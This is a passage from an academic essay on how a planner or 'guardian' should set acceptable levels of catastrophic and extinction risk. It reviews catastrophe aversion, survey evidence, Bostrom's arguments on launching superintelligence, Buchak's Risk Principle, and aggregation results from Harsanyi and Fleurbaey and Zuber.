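| 2 to 99 | 26.4% | 0 |
| 100 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Someone with catastrophe aversion prefers the separate risks. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion more generally as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. They call the opposite preference catastrophe acceptance.

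One argument for catastrophe acceptance starts from fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, considered planners who judge outcomes only by the number of deaths. He proved that any such planner who prefers to balance independent risks equally between people must also accept catastrophes. Two people are enough to see why:

- If one person faces a 20% risk of death and the other faces none, there is an 80% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of one.
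- If each faces an independent 10% risk, there is an 81% chance of no deaths, an 18% chance of one and a 1% chance of two.

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases, but with equal risks, no deaths and two deaths are both more likely. A planner who prefers equal risks must therefore think the second death does less harm than the first. If each further death also adds less harm than the one before, an event that kills 100 people is less than 100 times as bad as an event that kills one, and the planner prefers the shared risk.

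This conclusion is odd, because a concern for equality gives no direct reason to prefer either version of the disease when everyone has a 1% risk in both. It follows only because Keeney's planner has no way to express that concern except through the number of deaths. Equality also doesn't always require more spread in the number of deaths. If the 100 people draw lots and one of them dies, each has a 1% risk but there is always exactly one death. Keeney's proof leaves out such cases because it assumes independent risks. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends the proof to dependent risks and derives the conditions under which more equality makes a situation more catastrophic.

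The economist Thomas Schelling gave a better argument for sharing risks. He imagined a family of four who must fly and who know that one of the four available planes is defective, but not which one. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves, but if they fly together, there is almost no chance that some of them will survive to mourn the others.

The case for catastrophe aversion is that a group can lose things in one disaster that it wouldn't lose through scattered deaths. The American president and vice president fly separately so that if one dies in a crash, the other can govern. Sunstein compares the certain loss of 200 lives with a one in a million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of the American population. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he thinks losing 200 million people would do society much more than a million times the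 harm of losing 200.

Extinction leaves nobody to grieve, but it also leaves nobody to rebuild and prevents all future lives. If each of eight billion people faced an independent 1% risk of death, about 80 million would die, and humanity would recover. Keeney's planner would prefer a 1% chance of extinction to this outcome, but a risk-neutral planner who counts future people would strongly prefer the 80 million deaths. So a person can oppose extinction risks more strongly than other deadly risks without being averse to risk.

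### Experiments with accidents and diseases

Most experiments show catastrophe acceptance, although many policymakers assume that the public is catastrophe averse. In 1975, for example, the American nuclear regulator wrote that people seem to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. The table gives four of the studies they describe.

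| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| London Underground, 1995 | 222 people | 67% thought 25–30 deaths in separate accidents worse than 25–30 deaths in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident worse |
| Accident prevention, 1984 | Several hundred students | More than 70% would rather reduce the frequency of single-death accidents than of accidents with 300 deaths |
| Swedish traffic safety, 2012 | Members of the public and public administrators | The public preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents, while the administrators split about 40% to 40%, with 20% having no preference |
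| French public safety, 1991 | 22 senior administrators | Strong catastrophe aversion for accidents with 100 or 1,000 deaths |

Some of this evidence has little to do with catastrophes. Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses left everyone with an independent 10% risk of death. Giving the whole supply to the 50 northerners cut their risk to 5% but left the southerners at 15%. Both plans had ten expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 chose equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because the death toll varies more under equal doses, but only slightly, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96. The participants' judgments of which plan was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so they were probably choosing the fairer plan without thinking about the spread.

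In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save the other 99 in a group, or let all 100 run an independent 1% risk of dying. One hundred respondents chose the sacrifice, which is the catastrophe-averse option because it rules out two or more deaths. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to let everyone run the risk.

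The wording of a question can also change which option most people choose. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options were to save 200 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later experiment that stated both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

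People's attitudes also depend on the kind of hazard. They showed catastrophe aversion in a study of nuclear accidents but catastrophe acceptance in a study of road accidents. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread and other negative feelings explain the difference, since nuclear accidents are rare and individuals have little control over them, while road accidents are an everyday hazard that they can do much to control. If so, people may be more averse to an AI catastrophe, which they would also have little control over, than their answers about road accidents suggest.

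The two studies of officials suggest that they are less accepting of catastrophes than the public is, although the French sample was very small and its members were responsible for local safety. Some safety regulations are also averse to catastrophes. Regulators in several European countries set the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. A limit that is inversely proportional to the number of deaths is neutral about catastrophes, and one that falls faster is catastrophe averse. Kent's ceiling of 10⁻¹⁵ a year is neutral, because he scaled down a British limit for about five deaths in proportion to the world's population. If the limit fell with the square of the number of deaths, the ceiling would be about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ a year.

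### Judgements about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They said which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Anyone who chooses the second difference finds extinction uniquely bad, because they judge the last 20% of deaths to be worse than the first 80%.

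The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. It includes only those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, who made up 66% to 92% of each group.

| Version of the question | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855 people) | Oxford students (196 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not tested |
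| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Survivors have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

These judgements affect the choice of threshold. If extinction has a badness of 1, most people who received no further information give the 80% catastrophe a badness above 0.5. If they are risk-neutral about badness, they would rather take a 50% chance of extinction than accept the certain death of 80% of humanity. People who find extinction uniquely bad would make the opposite choice. In a study of 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, participants consistently judged extinction uniquely bad. A guardian that followed such specialists would sacrifice far more lives to prevent extinction than most of the public would want, at least judging by the public's first answers.

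The answers changed greatly when participants were told that the future would be good. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from people's beliefs and from what they are thinking about at the time. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely human extinction is this century. The median answer was 5% among the Americans and 15% among the Chinese participants, though the difference was not statistically significant. Asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority, the Americans gave a median answer of 30% and the Chinese participants 40%.

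These figures are not existential risk thresholds, because someone might put healthcare first when the risk of extinction is 10% and still refuse to add one percentage point of risk for any benefit. The answers were also inconsistent. Of the Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% said that extinction would have to be more likely than they believed it was before it should be the top priority. At least a third must have given both answers.

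In another experiment, half of the 1,000 American participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Their median answer to the same question about human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But the two groups gave almost the same answers about how to divide resources between extinction risk and issues such as healthcare and education. If people's priorities don't depend on the probabilities they state, those probabilities are a poor basis for a guardian's decisions.

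Polls about AI have a similar problem. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, since voters may care about extinction but doubt that politicians can prevent it, or expect it to happen long after their own deaths. Asking people how likely extinction is also doesn't show what risk they would accept in return for longer or richer lives.

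### Three reasons to refuse the same gamble

Suppose the guardian proposes a technology with a 20% chance of ending humanity. If it succeeds, it will make most people's futures 1.5 times as good. Ana is risk-neutral and agrees, but three other people refuse.

| Person | How they differ from Ana | Highest risk they would accept | Their estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | 33% | 20% |
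| Ben | Attitude: he is risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p² | 18% | 20% |
| Carla | Interests: she is rich and healthy, so her future would be only 1.2 times as good | 17% | 20% |
| Dev | Beliefs: he thinks the technology is more dangerous | 33% | 40% |

Good evidence that the risk is 20% would change Dev's mind. Carla would agree if the guardian gave her a large enough share of the benefits to make her future more than 1.25 times as good. Ben already accepts the guardian's estimate and would gain as much as Ana, but he won't agree unless the technology becomes safer or makes his future at least 1.56 times as good.

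Studies often fail to separate these causes. In one road safety experiment, participants said they would hold the authorities accountable for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as bad luck. Their preference for preventing small accidents, which looked like catastrophe acceptance, may therefore have come from a belief about which accidents are preventable.

### Age, health and wealth

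People with the same attitudes and beliefs can still want different thresholds because they stand to gain different amounts. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. The table applies his formula for the best launch date to people with different life expectancies. It assumes that safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year and that everyone values each year of life equally.

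| Years left without superintelligence | Risk at which launching is best for them | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 20 | 32% | 4 years |
| 8 | 54% | none |
| 1 | 90% | none |

The formula treats each person's death rate as constant, which probably makes the young look too willing to take risks. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a year and should want a risk well below 13%.

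Illness and poverty also lower the quality of the life someone stands to lose. If the choice is now or never and success would bring only 20 extra years, the cutoff is 33% for someone whose life would be no better afterwards and 67% for someone whose life would become twice as good.

People's stated preferences may not match their own interests. For example, an old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

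Bostrom also argues that we should launch earlier if we give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. The worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. He says the argument still applies to poor countries, even though their populations are young and young people can wait longer, because people there have fewer years left on average. The gap in remaining years is much smaller, though, than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years.

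Old people have fewer years left but have already had more, so whether they count as worse off depends on how we measure a life. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans than years lived so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived less. On that measure, people around 80 may be the worst off in rich countries, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people will.

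The prioritarian argument has two weaknesses. Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. If we instead rank them by how their lives turn out, a five-year-old who dies in a failed launch is much worse off than an 80-year-old who dies before rejuvenation becomes available. A prioritarian who ranks people this way might want to wait longer. The argument also assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might gain more than others, but sets this aside. If poor people had to wait 20 years for the new medicine, many would die before getting it, after running the same risk of extinction as everyone else. A guardian could remove this weakness by making equal access a condition of the launch.

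Wealth has a similar effect in Jones's simple model of how long to run a dangerous AI. A year of life is worth more years of consumption to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich should want to stop sooner. The table shows his formula's results for a curvature of 2 and growth of 10% a year.

| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of one's own consumption | Highest yearly risk worth starting AI for | Years of AI wanted at a 1% yearly risk |
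|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 4% | 11 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0.8% | none |

The general pattern is plausible, but the formula gives implausible results for the poorest people. Under this utility function, living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than being dead, which implies that people that poor should accept any risk for a richer life. Many people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living. A guardian that relied on the formula would greatly overestimate how much risk they would accept.

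### From small stakes to extinction

Estimates from small accidents can't safely be extended to extinction. In a road safety experiment with between one and six deaths a year, participants treated an accident that kills d people as about d^0.84 times as bad as one that kills one person. By that formula, killing 100 people in one accident is as bad as 48 single-death accidents, and killing all eight billion people is only as bad as about 208 million single-death accidents. If the exponent were 1.2, extinction would be as bad as about 765 billion. A modest increase in an exponent estimated from a few road deaths therefore makes extinction about 3,700 times as bad, and neither figure allows for the loss of future generations.

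Researchers can use real stakes if the gambles are about money, but caution about money may only reflect its diminishing value, in which case it isn't evidence of how people value lives. In one experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, people paid significantly more to insure against losses that were independent of other people's than against losses that everyone would suffer together. This fits the idea that people mind a misfortune less if they share it, but sharing a financial loss is very different from dying along with everyone else.

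In a game designed to resemble climate change, each player in a group of six received €40 and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they faced a 90% chance of losing it. If everyone had contributed €2 a round, each player would have kept €20 for certain, compared with an expected €4 if nobody contributed. Only half of the ten groups reached the target. Players in the other groups may have expected each other to contribute too little, so their failure doesn't show that they were willing to accept a 90% risk.

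Questions about mass deaths have to be hypothetical, and people find very large numbers hard to grasp emotionally, so some apparent catastrophe acceptance may arise because people fail to imagine the outcome. Schubert and colleagues found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, in both the British and the American samples. People might therefore accept less extinction risk after careful thought than they would in a survey.

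## Choosing for people whose risk attitudes differ

A guardian that wants to respect people's attitudes to risk has to learn what they are, and it can't ask people who don't exist yet. It also has to combine billions of different attitudes into one decision, which is harder because several principles that seem obvious can't all be satisfied at once.

### The Risk Principle

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, we should choose for another person using their own attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume they are as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person can be, which she tentatively puts at the five-to-one limit described earlier.

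The technology described earlier would make a person's future 1.5 times as good if it didn't kill them. The guardian may accept a risk of death of up to 33% for risk-neutral Ana and 18% for cautious Ben. For a stranger, the guardian may accept only about 15%, because the stranger might be even more cautious than Ben.

Buchak's reason is that people can fairly complain about risks that others take for them. If we follow her principle and the gamble goes badly, we can reply that the person would have taken the same risk, or that every reasonable person would have. She thinks this fits ordinary practice. A carpool driver who finds that the rear seatbelts don't work needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to repair them and arrive late, even if the passengers would all have preferred to travel without working seatbelts.

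But a person could also complain that we were too timid and deprived them of a much better life. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why this complaint should count for less. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh call the asymmetry unprincipled and suggest more even-handed defaults, such as the average of all reasonable attitudes. They also describe someone giving a raffle ticket instead of an equally valuable sum of cash. Most people see nothing wrong with this, but a principle that assumes extreme caution would imply that it is wrong. The example supports their explanation of Pettigrew's hiking case, which is based on harm without consent rather than on risk as such. The distinction matters little for existential risk, since extinction would harm everyone alive.

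Buchak says her principle allows us to attribute to a stranger the typical risk attitude of people of the same age or nationality if such statistics are good evidence about the stranger. Weak evidence isn't enough, though it would be enough when choosing ice cream for a friend, because neither flavour is the safe default. A guardian could probably learn most living people's attitudes, so it would need the default mainly for future people.

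### Future people and the climate

Buchak extends the principle to future people in three steps:

1. We don't know how cautious future people will be, and we can't assume that they will be like us. A small group may decide for a larger one if the larger group authorizes it or if the small group is a representative sample. Future people have authorized nobody, and we have no good reason to think we are a representative sample of them.
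2. We must therefore treat future people as maximally risk-avoidant, within reason.
3. If a decision mostly affects a large group of future people, their preferences must count at least as much as those of people now alive, so the decision itself must be very risk-avoidant.

Buchak calls the conclusion the Future Risk-Avoidance Principle. Replying to Mogensen in *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew (2023) assumes nearly the opposite about future people: most of them will probably be risk-averse, because most people are now. Both assumptions favour caution, but Pettigrew's supports only as much caution as ordinary people have, while Buchak's requires the guardian to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

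Her climate example, used earlier as a standard gamble for future people, also includes people now alive. The chance of disaster is again 5% with unlimited emissions and 1% with strict limits.

| | Disaster: present people | Disaster: future people | No disaster: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | −1,000 | −10,000 | 500 |
| Strict limits | −1,000 | −10,000 | 0 |

Putting these utilities into her formula gives the following values.

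| | Present people, risk-neutral | Future people, risk-neutral | Future people, r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | 425 | −25 | −764 |
| Strict limits | −10 | −100 | −248 |

If everyone is risk-neutral, both groups prefer unlimited emissions. If future people are nearly as cautious as Buchak allows, they prefer strict limits by 516 units, which outweighs the present group's preference of 435 for unlimited emissions even if the groups are the same size. Future people prefer the limits under any power function with k above about 1.18, so the assumption of near-maximal caution matters more for how strong their preference is than for which policy they prefer.

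Buchak offers her principle as an alternative to the strong precautionary principle, which critics say has no deeper justification, has a vague trigger, and ignores what precautions sacrifice. Her principle follows from a general theory of risk and has no trigger, since every probability counts to some degree. It also takes account of those sacrifices. If unlimited emissions gave everyone more than about 1,090 units instead of 500, even the cautious future people in the example would prefer unlimited emissions.

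She leaves open what to do when present people would enjoy great benefits, future people would bear terrible risks, and the present people are fairly tolerant of risk. The launch of superintelligence that Bostrom discusses is such a case if future people count, because people now alive could gain centuries of life by risking everything that comes later.

### Choices that shape who will be cautious

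Derek Parfit pointed out that many policies affect who will exist, as well as how well off people will be. This creates the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how a choice can wrong people who would not have existed without it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh apply Parfit's point to risk attitudes, since a choice that affects who will exist can also affect how cautious those people are.

In one of their examples, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up fond of risk. Suppose a very happy life is worth 100, a satisfactory life 50 and a very unhappy life 0, and that the earlier child has r(p) = p² and the later child has r(p) = √p.

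| | Value of the turbulent life (100 or 0) | Value of the stable life (50) |
|---|---|---|
| By the earlier child's attitude | 25 | 50 |
| By the later child's attitude | 71 | 50 |

If she has the earlier child, that child's risk attitude implies that she should have waited. If she waits, the later child's attitude implies that she should have had a child earlier. Either choice is wrong under a rule that defers to the people affected, so the rule can't guide her.

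One remedy is to judge each option only by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it. The earlier option is then worth 25 and the later one 50, so she should wait. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this rule can favour an option that is worse in every respect. Suppose any child she has will have an even chance of a life worth 100 or 0. Growing up in a quiet suburb adds 5 to either life but makes the child cautious, while growing up in a hectic city centre makes the child bold. The suburb is worth 30 by the suburban child's attitude and the city is worth 71 by the city child's, so the rule recommends the city, even though the child's life there would be worth 5 less whether it went well or badly.

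This is a serious objection to any rule that uses the actual attitudes of future people. It has less force against Buchak's default, which is the same whoever comes to exist. But the default applies only when their attitudes are unknown, so the guardian can rely on it less the better it can predict how its policies will shape people's characters. The guardian could decide to use the cautious default for future people even when it knows their attitudes, but it would then no longer be deferring to them.

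### Adding first or weighing first

Even if everyone already exists and their risk attitudes are known, the guardian has to decide whether to add up welfare or account for risk first. It can add first, totaling everyone's welfare in each possible state of the world and then applying a risk function to the totals. Or it can weigh first, applying each person's risk function to their own prospects and then adding up the results. When everyone is risk-neutral, both methods always give the same result.

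Mogensen, drawing on work by the philosophers Jacob Nebel and Richard Bradley, shows how they diverge in a two-person version of the Allais choices. Afryea and Beom-seok both have the common Allais preferences. We must choose one of two gambles for them, and the outcome depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn. As before, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
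|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gamble E: total** | **1** | **3** | **1** |
| Gamble F: Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Gamble F: total** | **1** | **3** | **1** |

With r(p) = p², each person's prospects have the same values as in the one-person version. Afryea's are worth 0.9901 under E and 1 under F, and Beom-seok's are worth 0.0121 and 0.02. The sum is 1.0022 under E and 1.02 under F.

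Weighing first therefore favours F, which both people prefer. Adding first gives 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.02 for both gambles, because their totals are equal for every ticket.

Choosing F follows from ex ante Pareto, the principle that if everyone affected prefers one gamble to another, so should the person choosing for them. A planner who adds first could follow the principle here by using unanimity to break the tie, but not in general. Suppose every prize in F were worth half a percent less. F would be worth 0.995 to Afryea and 0.0199 to Beom-seok, so both would still prefer it. But E would have the higher total on every ticket, so a planner who adds first would have to choose E.

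The methods give different results because Afryea and Beom-seok do well on different tickets. The methods agree if everyone has the same risk function and the same outcomes are better or worse for everyone. In the climate example, disaster is bad for both groups, so with k = 2.5 for everyone, both methods give unlimited emissions a value of −444 and strict limits a value of −273. With a shared risk function, they also agree about a gamble that would either improve everyone's life or kill everyone.

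Applying each person's risk attitude before adding across people can give a very different answer from adding first when people face risks separately. Suppose a treatment for all eight billion people has a 60% chance of doubling the value of each person's remaining life and a 40% chance of killing them. If everyone's risk function is r(p) = p², the treatment is worth 0.72 to each person, compared with 1 for refusing, so everyone refuses. If it works or fails for everyone at once, a guardian that adds first also values it at 0.72 of the current total and forbids it. If it works or fails for each person independently, the total is almost certain to rise by about 20%, so the same guardian imposes the treatment and kills about 3.2 billion people who would all have refused it, because its risk aversion applies only to the total.

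### Does respect require weighing first?

Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts Buchak's reasons for the Risk Principle should choose F. The principle rests on the idea that we must be able to justify the risks we take to each person who bears them. Afryea and Beom-seok would both choose F for themselves, so we could justify F, but not E, to each of them.

Ann and Bob's policies raised the same difficulty. F has no better outcomes than E, so an impartial planner who cares only about outcomes must be indifferent between them. Mogensen concludes that weighing first is incompatible with consequentialism, which holds that only the value of outcomes determines what we should do. This undermines Pettigrew's extinction argument, because he addresses it to total utilitarians, who are consequentialists. If they combine everyone's attitudes into one risk function and apply it to total welfare, they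 are adding first, and can't claim to respect people's attitudes in the way that motivates the Risk Principle.

A defender of F might say that impartiality concerns people's prospects, not the final distribution of benefits. On that view, we must treat two policies as equally good only if they offer the same set of prospects, and E and F don't. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find this principle plausible but raise a problem for choices like F. If choosing F over E burdened a third person, it would be hard to justify the burden to them, because nobody could point to any way in which the outcome was better.

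To defend adding first, Pettigrew argues that we must justify our risk function to people, not the choice itself. He compares attitudes to risk with beliefs. Suppose Asa and Bea are both rational and have the same evidence about whether a stock index will rise, but Asa thinks the chance is 50% and Bea thinks it is 25%. Total utilitarianism determines how good each outcome is, but not whose probabilities to use. We could choose probabilities that we can justify to both of them and still value only welfare. He thinks we can choose a risk function in the same way.

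He accepts that the result may go against a unanimous preference:

| | Index rises | Index doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | Asa 2, Bea 2 | Asa 2, Bea 2 |
| Gamble | Asa 5, Bea 0 | Asa 0, Bea 5 |

Asa and Bea are now both risk-averse and agree that the odds are even. With r(p) = p², each values the gamble at 1.25 and prefers the safe option. But the gamble gives a total of 5 whatever happens, compared with 4 for the safe option, so Pettigrew would choose the gamble. He would explain that each of them was considering their own welfare, while he was considering the total.

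This is a reasonable answer when the gamble produces more welfare, but it's weaker for Mogensen's gambles, where the totals are equal. Mogensen replies that a planner who chose E could say only that E was the best choice, or tied for best, by Afryea and Beom-seok's own risk function. That would be true for any risk function, so this justification shows no regard for theirs. He adds that if pursuing the good is the only source of moral reasons, and no risk function is better than another for pursuing it, then a consequentialist has no reason to prefer the one that the people affected would accept. The requirement to justify the choice to them must then come from something other than pursuing the good.

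Pettigrew's position is consistent if he adds that requirement as a separate moral principle. But it's then fair to ask why people are entitled to a say in the risk function but not in the choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The conflict between what people prefer and what produces the best outcomes is much older than Buchak's theory. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about planners who choose for a group. Suppose that the planner's and every member's preferences between gambles fit expected-utility theory, and that the planner accepts ex ante Pareto and is indifferent whenever all the members are. Then the planner must rank gambles by the expected value of a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

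The reason is that, under these assumptions, the planner's valuation of a gamble can depend only on each person's expected utility. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two gambles, so the planner's valuation must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities (plus a constant) always has this property. For example, suppose a planner maximizes the expected square root of total utility to be more cautious than the people it serves. Two people can each take an even chance of 2 units of utility or nothing, sharing the same luck, or 0.75 units each for certain. Both prefer the gamble, since its expected utility for each of them is 1. The planner values the gamble at 1 and the certain option at the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, so it overrules them.

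Harsanyi's theorem is an argument that a guardian should add no caution of its own. But people's utilities already include their caution, so the theorem does not commit the guardian to accepting a 50% risk to double the value of the future. If everyone would accept a risk of at most 10% for that doubling, the doubled future has a utility of only 1.11 for each of them, and the guardian's threshold is 10%.

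The theorem yields the 50% threshold only if we assume that people maximize their own expected welfare, which philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had no right to assume this, because welfare may not depend on how people gamble. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, supports them with an example about pain. If you care about someone only for their own sake, you would rather learn that they were in less pain, whatever their attitude to risk. But if their attitude to risk partly determined their welfare, it would sometimes make up for the extra pain, and you should then be indifferent. He grants that the example doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does make the hypothesis hard to believe.

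Harsanyi's theorem constrains the form of the guardian's rule but doesn't set the weights on people's utilities. Suppose half of humanity would accept a risk of up to 50% to double the future and the other half a risk of up to 10%. If we give everyone a utility of 0 for catastrophe and 1 for the present future, the doubled future has an average utility of 1.56 and the guardian's threshold is 36%. If we instead give everyone 0 for catastrophe and 1 for the doubled future, the present future has an average utility of 0.7 and the threshold is 30%. Other weights can produce any threshold between 10% and 50%. To choose a threshold, the guardian must therefore decide how to compare a cautious person's utility with a bold person's.

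### Where the principles collide

If welfare is separate from attitudes to risk, then ex ante Pareto conflicts with statewise dominance. Statewise dominance is the principle that if one policy's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state of the world, the first policy is at least as good. Cibinel proves a result of this kind, which he describes as essentially a variant of one by the philosopher Simon Blessenohl. The conflict arises in a simple case where Ana is risk-neutral and Ben is cautious. One of them will get 4 units of welfare for certain, and the other will get 10 or nothing, depending on a coin toss.

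| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the gamble | Ana 10, Ben 4 | Ana 0, Ben 4 |
| Ben takes the gamble | Ana 4, Ben 10 | Ana 4, Ben 0 |

Ana prefers the gamble and Ben prefers the certain 4 units, so both want Ana to take the gamble and Ben to get the 4 units. By ex ante Pareto, that policy is better than the reverse. But whichever way the coin lands, the two policies produce the same two amounts and differ only in who gets which, so an impartial planner must regard the outcomes as equally good. By statewise dominance, the policies are then equally good, so the two principles conflict. This happens whether Ben's caution comes from a curved utility function or a risk function, so expected-utility theory doesn't remove the conflict when people's attitudes differ. The same principles conflict in Mogensen's table, where people have the same attitudes but depart from expected-utility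 theory.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a deeper conflict that arises even for one person at a time, not only under policies that give people different luck. They show that three principles can't all hold: statewise dominance, respect for individual preferences about risk, and the principle that when there is no risk, attitudes to risk are irrelevant to how well off someone is. Economists usually take the third for granted when they compare people's incomes.

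The proof works for any two people who agree about sure outcomes but have different attitudes to risk. Suppose two people both prefer more income to less, but one is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of income, and the other is risk-neutral. Each can choose between $22,500 for certain and an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000.

1. A person with $10,000 is equally well off whether they are cautious or not, since no risk remains. The same is true of $22,500 and $40,000.
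2. The cautious person facing the coin toss is therefore exactly as well off as the risk-neutral person facing it, however the coin lands. By statewise dominance, they are equally well off before it lands. They are also equally well off with the certain $22,500.
3. The cautious person is indifferent between the two options, since the average of 100 and 200 is 150, the square root of 22,500. If we respect this preference, the options are equally good for them.
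4. The options must then be equally good for the risk-neutral person too. But that person prefers the coin toss, which is worth $25,000 on average.

Fleurbaey and Zuber extend the proof to groups, using a version of the Pareto principle that applies only when people are "in the same boat", meaning that in each state everyone is as well off as everyone else. An extinction risk whose benefits everyone shared equally would come close to meeting this condition, so the conflict remains for existential risks, even though adding first and weighing first agree about many of them.

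### What each escape gives up

At least one of the principles has to go, and each choice produces a different kind of guardian.

| Principle given up | How the guardian evaluates a risky policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | It finds the sure outcome that each person likes as much as their gamble, and compares those | It can make plans that it knows it will regret |
| Ex ante Pareto | It uses one standard attitude to risk for everyone | It can impose gambles that everyone refuses |
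| Ignoring attitudes when there is no risk | It adds up people's own utilities on a common scale | People's attitudes affect what they receive even when nothing is uncertain |

Fleurbaey and Zuber think giving up dominance is the least attractive option. Suppose an education programme would make the next generation risk-neutral instead of cautious, but they must pay for it. Without the programme, they have an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000, which a cautious person finds as good as $22,500 for certain. With it, they have an even chance of $9,000 or $37,000, which is worth $23,000 to a risk-neutral person. The guardian would approve the programme even though it leaves people poorer whichever way things turn out, and even though the guardian knows it will judge the programme a mistake once the uncertainty is over. Weighing first also gives up dominance, since in Mogensen's table it ranks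 F above E although their outcomes are equally good on every ticket.

Giving up ex ante Pareto avoids such regrets. The guardian then respects people's preferences when there is no risk but ignores their attitudes to risk. Adding first is one way to do this, because the guardian applies one risk function to the totals. Fleurbaey and Zuber call ignoring people's attitudes "quite disrespectful" unless there is a reason to distrust them. If the guardian used a risk-neutral standard, it would greatly overestimate how well off a very cautious person is when facing a large gamble.

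Sometimes there is such a reason, since people may agree on a gamble only because they hold incompatible beliefs. Cibinel defends ex ante Pareto only when everyone shares the same evidence and has rational preferences. A guardian that forecast much better than the public could therefore overrule Dev, whose objection rests on his beliefs, but it would need a different justification to overrule Ben, whose objection rests on his attitude to risk.

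The remaining option keeps both dominance and ex ante Pareto, as Harsanyi's rule does, but it lets people's attitudes to risk affect comparisons that involve no risk. Cibinel gives an example with one risk-neutral person and one cautious person.

| Welfare someone could receive for certain | Utility if it goes to the risk-neutral person | Utility if it goes to the cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
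| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |

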